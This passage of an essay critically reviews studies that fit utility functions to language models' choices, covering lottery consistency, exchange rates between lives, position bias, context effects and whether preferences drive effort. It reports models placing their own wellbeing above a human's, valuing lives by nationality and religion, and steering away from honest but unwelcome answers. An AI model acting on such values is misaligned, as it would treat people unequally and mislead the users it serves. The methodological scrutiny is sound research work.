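On these assumptions, the weakest models' valuations are almost unrelated to the prizes. The strongest models do much better, but a model that placed each lottery somewhere between its prizes could score about as well. Some of the remaining error may come from sampling, since each pair has only 20 answers. The trend shows that capable models value lotteries more sensibly, but an average error of 0.3 is too large to establish that the two scales agree. A more informative test would divide each error by the gap between the lottery's prizes and compare the result with the error from utilities that are in the right order but evenly spaced.

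Even close agreement could result from simple arithmetic. A model that reads "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" might calculate an expected value of $50 and answer as if the lottery were $50. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also tested implicit lotteries, whose descriptions give no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average over individual candidates. The error on these lotteries also fell as models became more capable, though the correlation was weaker, at −0.68. This makes simple arithmetic a less likely explanation, but the comparison now also depends on the probability assigned to each candidate.

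They found a similar pattern with short stories about causes and effects. In one, working hard gives Bob a 70 percent chance of promotion and a 30 percent chance of burning out, while not working for a promotion makes it much less likely. The utility of working hard should then be 0.7 times the utility of promotion plus 0.3 times the utility of burnout. Across 20 such stories, more capable models came closer to the expected weighted average. When the stories had implausible odds, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the errors were much larger and more capable models no longer did better. The models may therefore have been relying on what usually follows from hard work rather than the stated odds.

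If the two scales agreed closely, the fitted utilities would predict how a model chooses under risk, which fitting them to noisy choices alone cannot guarantee. They still wouldn't show how much the outcomes matter to the model, just as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities don't show how much people's welfare differs.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The best-known results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices imply trading roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. The utilities also place GPT-4o's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that a model asked directly whether it values one country's people over another's may answer that it does not.

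To calculate these rates, they fitted utilities to outcomes that involve different quantities of each good, then drew a curve through the results for each good:

U = a·ln N + b

Here N is the quantity, and a and b can differ between goods. Each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility, whether from 1 to 2 lives or from 1 million to 2 million. If N lives in the United States are as good as M lives in Japan, then

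a_US·ln N + b_US = a_J·ln M + b_J

Solving for N and dividing by M gives the exchange rate:

N / M = e^((b_J − b_US)/a_US) · M^(a_J/a_US − 1)

If the slopes are equal, the second factor is 1 and the rate is the same at every quantity. Otherwise the rate changes with M. The table shows how a rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life changes as the number of Japanese lives grows.

| Japanese slope divided by US slope | Rate for 1 Japanese life | Rate for 1,000 | Rate for 100,000 |
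|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 20 | 32 |

In the first row, lives in the two countries have equal value at a quantity of 100,000, and above that American lives have the higher value. A single exchange rate is therefore meaningful only if the slopes are equal or the quantity is stated.

Small errors in utility can also become large errors in the rate. Suppose both slopes are 0.2, so going from one life to a million adds about 2.8 to utility. A gap of 0.46 between the curves then gives a rate of 10, but a gap of 0.36 gives 6 and 0.56 gives 16. Mazeika and colleagues dropped any good whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22. With these slopes, an error that large at one quantity would change the rate there by a factor of three.

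The slopes may be wrong if the comparisons include different quantities of the same good. Choosing 100 Japanese lives over 10 is easy, so the answers would be nearly unanimous and make the curve too steep. If the gap stays at 0.46, doubling both slopes reduces the rate from 10 to 3.2. Slopes that are too steep would therefore make the published rates understate how unequally the model treats the two countries.

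The choice of curve matters more when the rate lies outside the range of quantities tested. Suppose saving 1, 10 and 100 Americans has utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5, and saving one Japanese person has a utility of 0.5. The best logarithmic curve gives a rate of 3.6, and a straight line between the first two points gives 5.5. Any increasing curve through the points gives a rate between 1 and 10. But if saving the Japanese person has a utility of 2, the same logarithmic curve gives a rate of about 360. A curve that keeps halving the gain from each tenfold increase also fits the three points but never reaches 2, so no number of American lives would be enough. The logarithmic curve's mean squared error is only 0.014, so it would pass the filter.

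In principle, exchange rates don't need cardinal utility. If ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, the two utilities stay equal under any increasing transformation. An analyst could compare one Japanese life with 5, 10 and 20 American lives and look for the number at which the model chooses each side half the time. This would test the tenfold rate without fitting a curve or assuming a link function.

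The wording of the outcomes creates another uncertainty. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions leave the rest of the world unspecified, so different models' choices can reflect different assumptions about its current state. If a model's choices presupposed that cancer had already been cured, the news that cancer had been cured might receive a low utility. The researchers report that this causes little distortion in practice, but think a common starting point would make comparisons between models more reliable.

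### Always answering "A"

A model choosing between two outcomes may favour the one in a particular position. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often picked "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference. For example, GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, which improved predictions on held-out pairs for a wide range of models.

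These results show that a position bias need not hide the order of the outcomes. But they would also be expected if the model had a real preference between $3,000 and the car that was weaker than its bias towards "A". In that case, averaging would distort the utility gaps. For example, if choices follow the logistic curve and the bias makes an indifferent model pick the first option 95 percent of the time, true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 would appear as about 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 after averaging. The largest gap would then look about nine times the smallest instead of four.

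*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found large position biases in several of the 20 newer models it tested. It estimated the bias and the utilities together, which avoids this distortion if the bias is the same for every pair. If models favour a position only when they are indifferent, averaging is better. Testing sums close to $3,000 could help distinguish the two explanations, because if the bias is fixed, the split between money and car should start to shift before the model becomes consistent.

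### Choices made during a task

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether superficial changes to the prompts affected the utilities. They translated the questions, changed the punctuation and the option labels, and placed the questions after long records of software work. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, each model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the task the model was doing when it chose. Five models made choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. In each setting, the models compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 outcomes and could reason before answering.

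The order of the outcomes was mostly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none in the other settings. In a separate experiment on ranking countries, the same researchers found that changing the task affected one Llama model much more than rewording the question or changing how randomly the model generated its answers.

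Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates changed by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. Their rate is one outcome's utility divided by another's, with "no change" set to 0, so it differs from the number of American lives that equal a Japanese life. If two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1, expected utility theory implies that a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of no change are together as good as the second for certain, but not that two units of the second are as good as one of the first.

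The ratio is also very sensitive to small changes in the denominator when that utility is near zero. If the utility rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratio halves. This may explain why the ratios for the most variable 5 percent of pairs changed by a factor of more than 38 on average. Dividing by the utility of receiving $1 million or $100 million should be more stable, but the median rate for human lives still varied by a factor of about 1.9 on that measure.

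Trhlik and colleagues conclude that fitted utilities describe a model in a particular setting, and the changes in rank support this. They leave open whether the setting changes what the model prefers or only what it thinks the user wants it to write. Either way, a developer who measures utilities without giving the model a task can't assume that the exchange rates will hold when it writes a news article.

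### Choosing a task and then doing it

Stating a preference for a kayak has no consequences for a language model. Wang and colleagues therefore had models choose between two tasks and then perform the one they chose. The tasks included converting temperatures, answering questions from the website Quora and starting on professional work. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles among them, as in *Utility Engineering*.

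Wang and colleagues measure the strength of a model's preferences by how far the fitted win probabilities are from one half. A model that chooses more consistently therefore counts as having stronger preferences, whether its utility gaps are larger or its noise is smaller. Repeated choices can't separate these explanations, as in the example of Ann, Ben and Carl.

Wang and colleagues' results are more informative about the order of models' preferences. Nearly every model's favourite questions were ones they had designed to elicit what models write when free to choose. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. The typical rank correlation between two models' preferences was 0.79 across types of question and about 0.5 to 0.6 across sectors of professional work.

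### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If fitted utilities measured what a model was trying to bring about, they should also predict how hard it works. Mazeika and colleagues found some connection with behaviour outside the paired questions. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. These answers are still stated choices, so they don't show whether the utilities predict effort.

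Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested directly whether models put more effort into work that would bring about outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models over policies and over saving lives of different nationalities, religions and species. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Each model wrote two versions of each piece, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of language models judged which version was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

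| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The high-utility outcomes had no detectable effect, and the interval is consistent with only a small one. The other rows make several simple explanations for this unlikely. The models could write better when told to, and the judges could tell the difference. The harmful outcomes made the work worse, so the models did not completely ignore the promised consequences.

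The utilities may still be meaningful despite this result. A model might prefer one outcome but not treat its effort as affecting an imaginary sponsor's decision. Many of the low-ranked outcomes also involved saving lives, so high- and low-ranked outcomes might both have been sufficient incentives. That second explanation is less convincing because Zhou and Ackerman found that offering highly preferred outcomes did not improve the work even compared with offering none.

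The experiment shows that accurately predicting a model's paired choices is not enough to predict its effort. Slama and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A fitted utility may therefore be more useful for predicting what a model recommends or refuses to do than how well it does its work.
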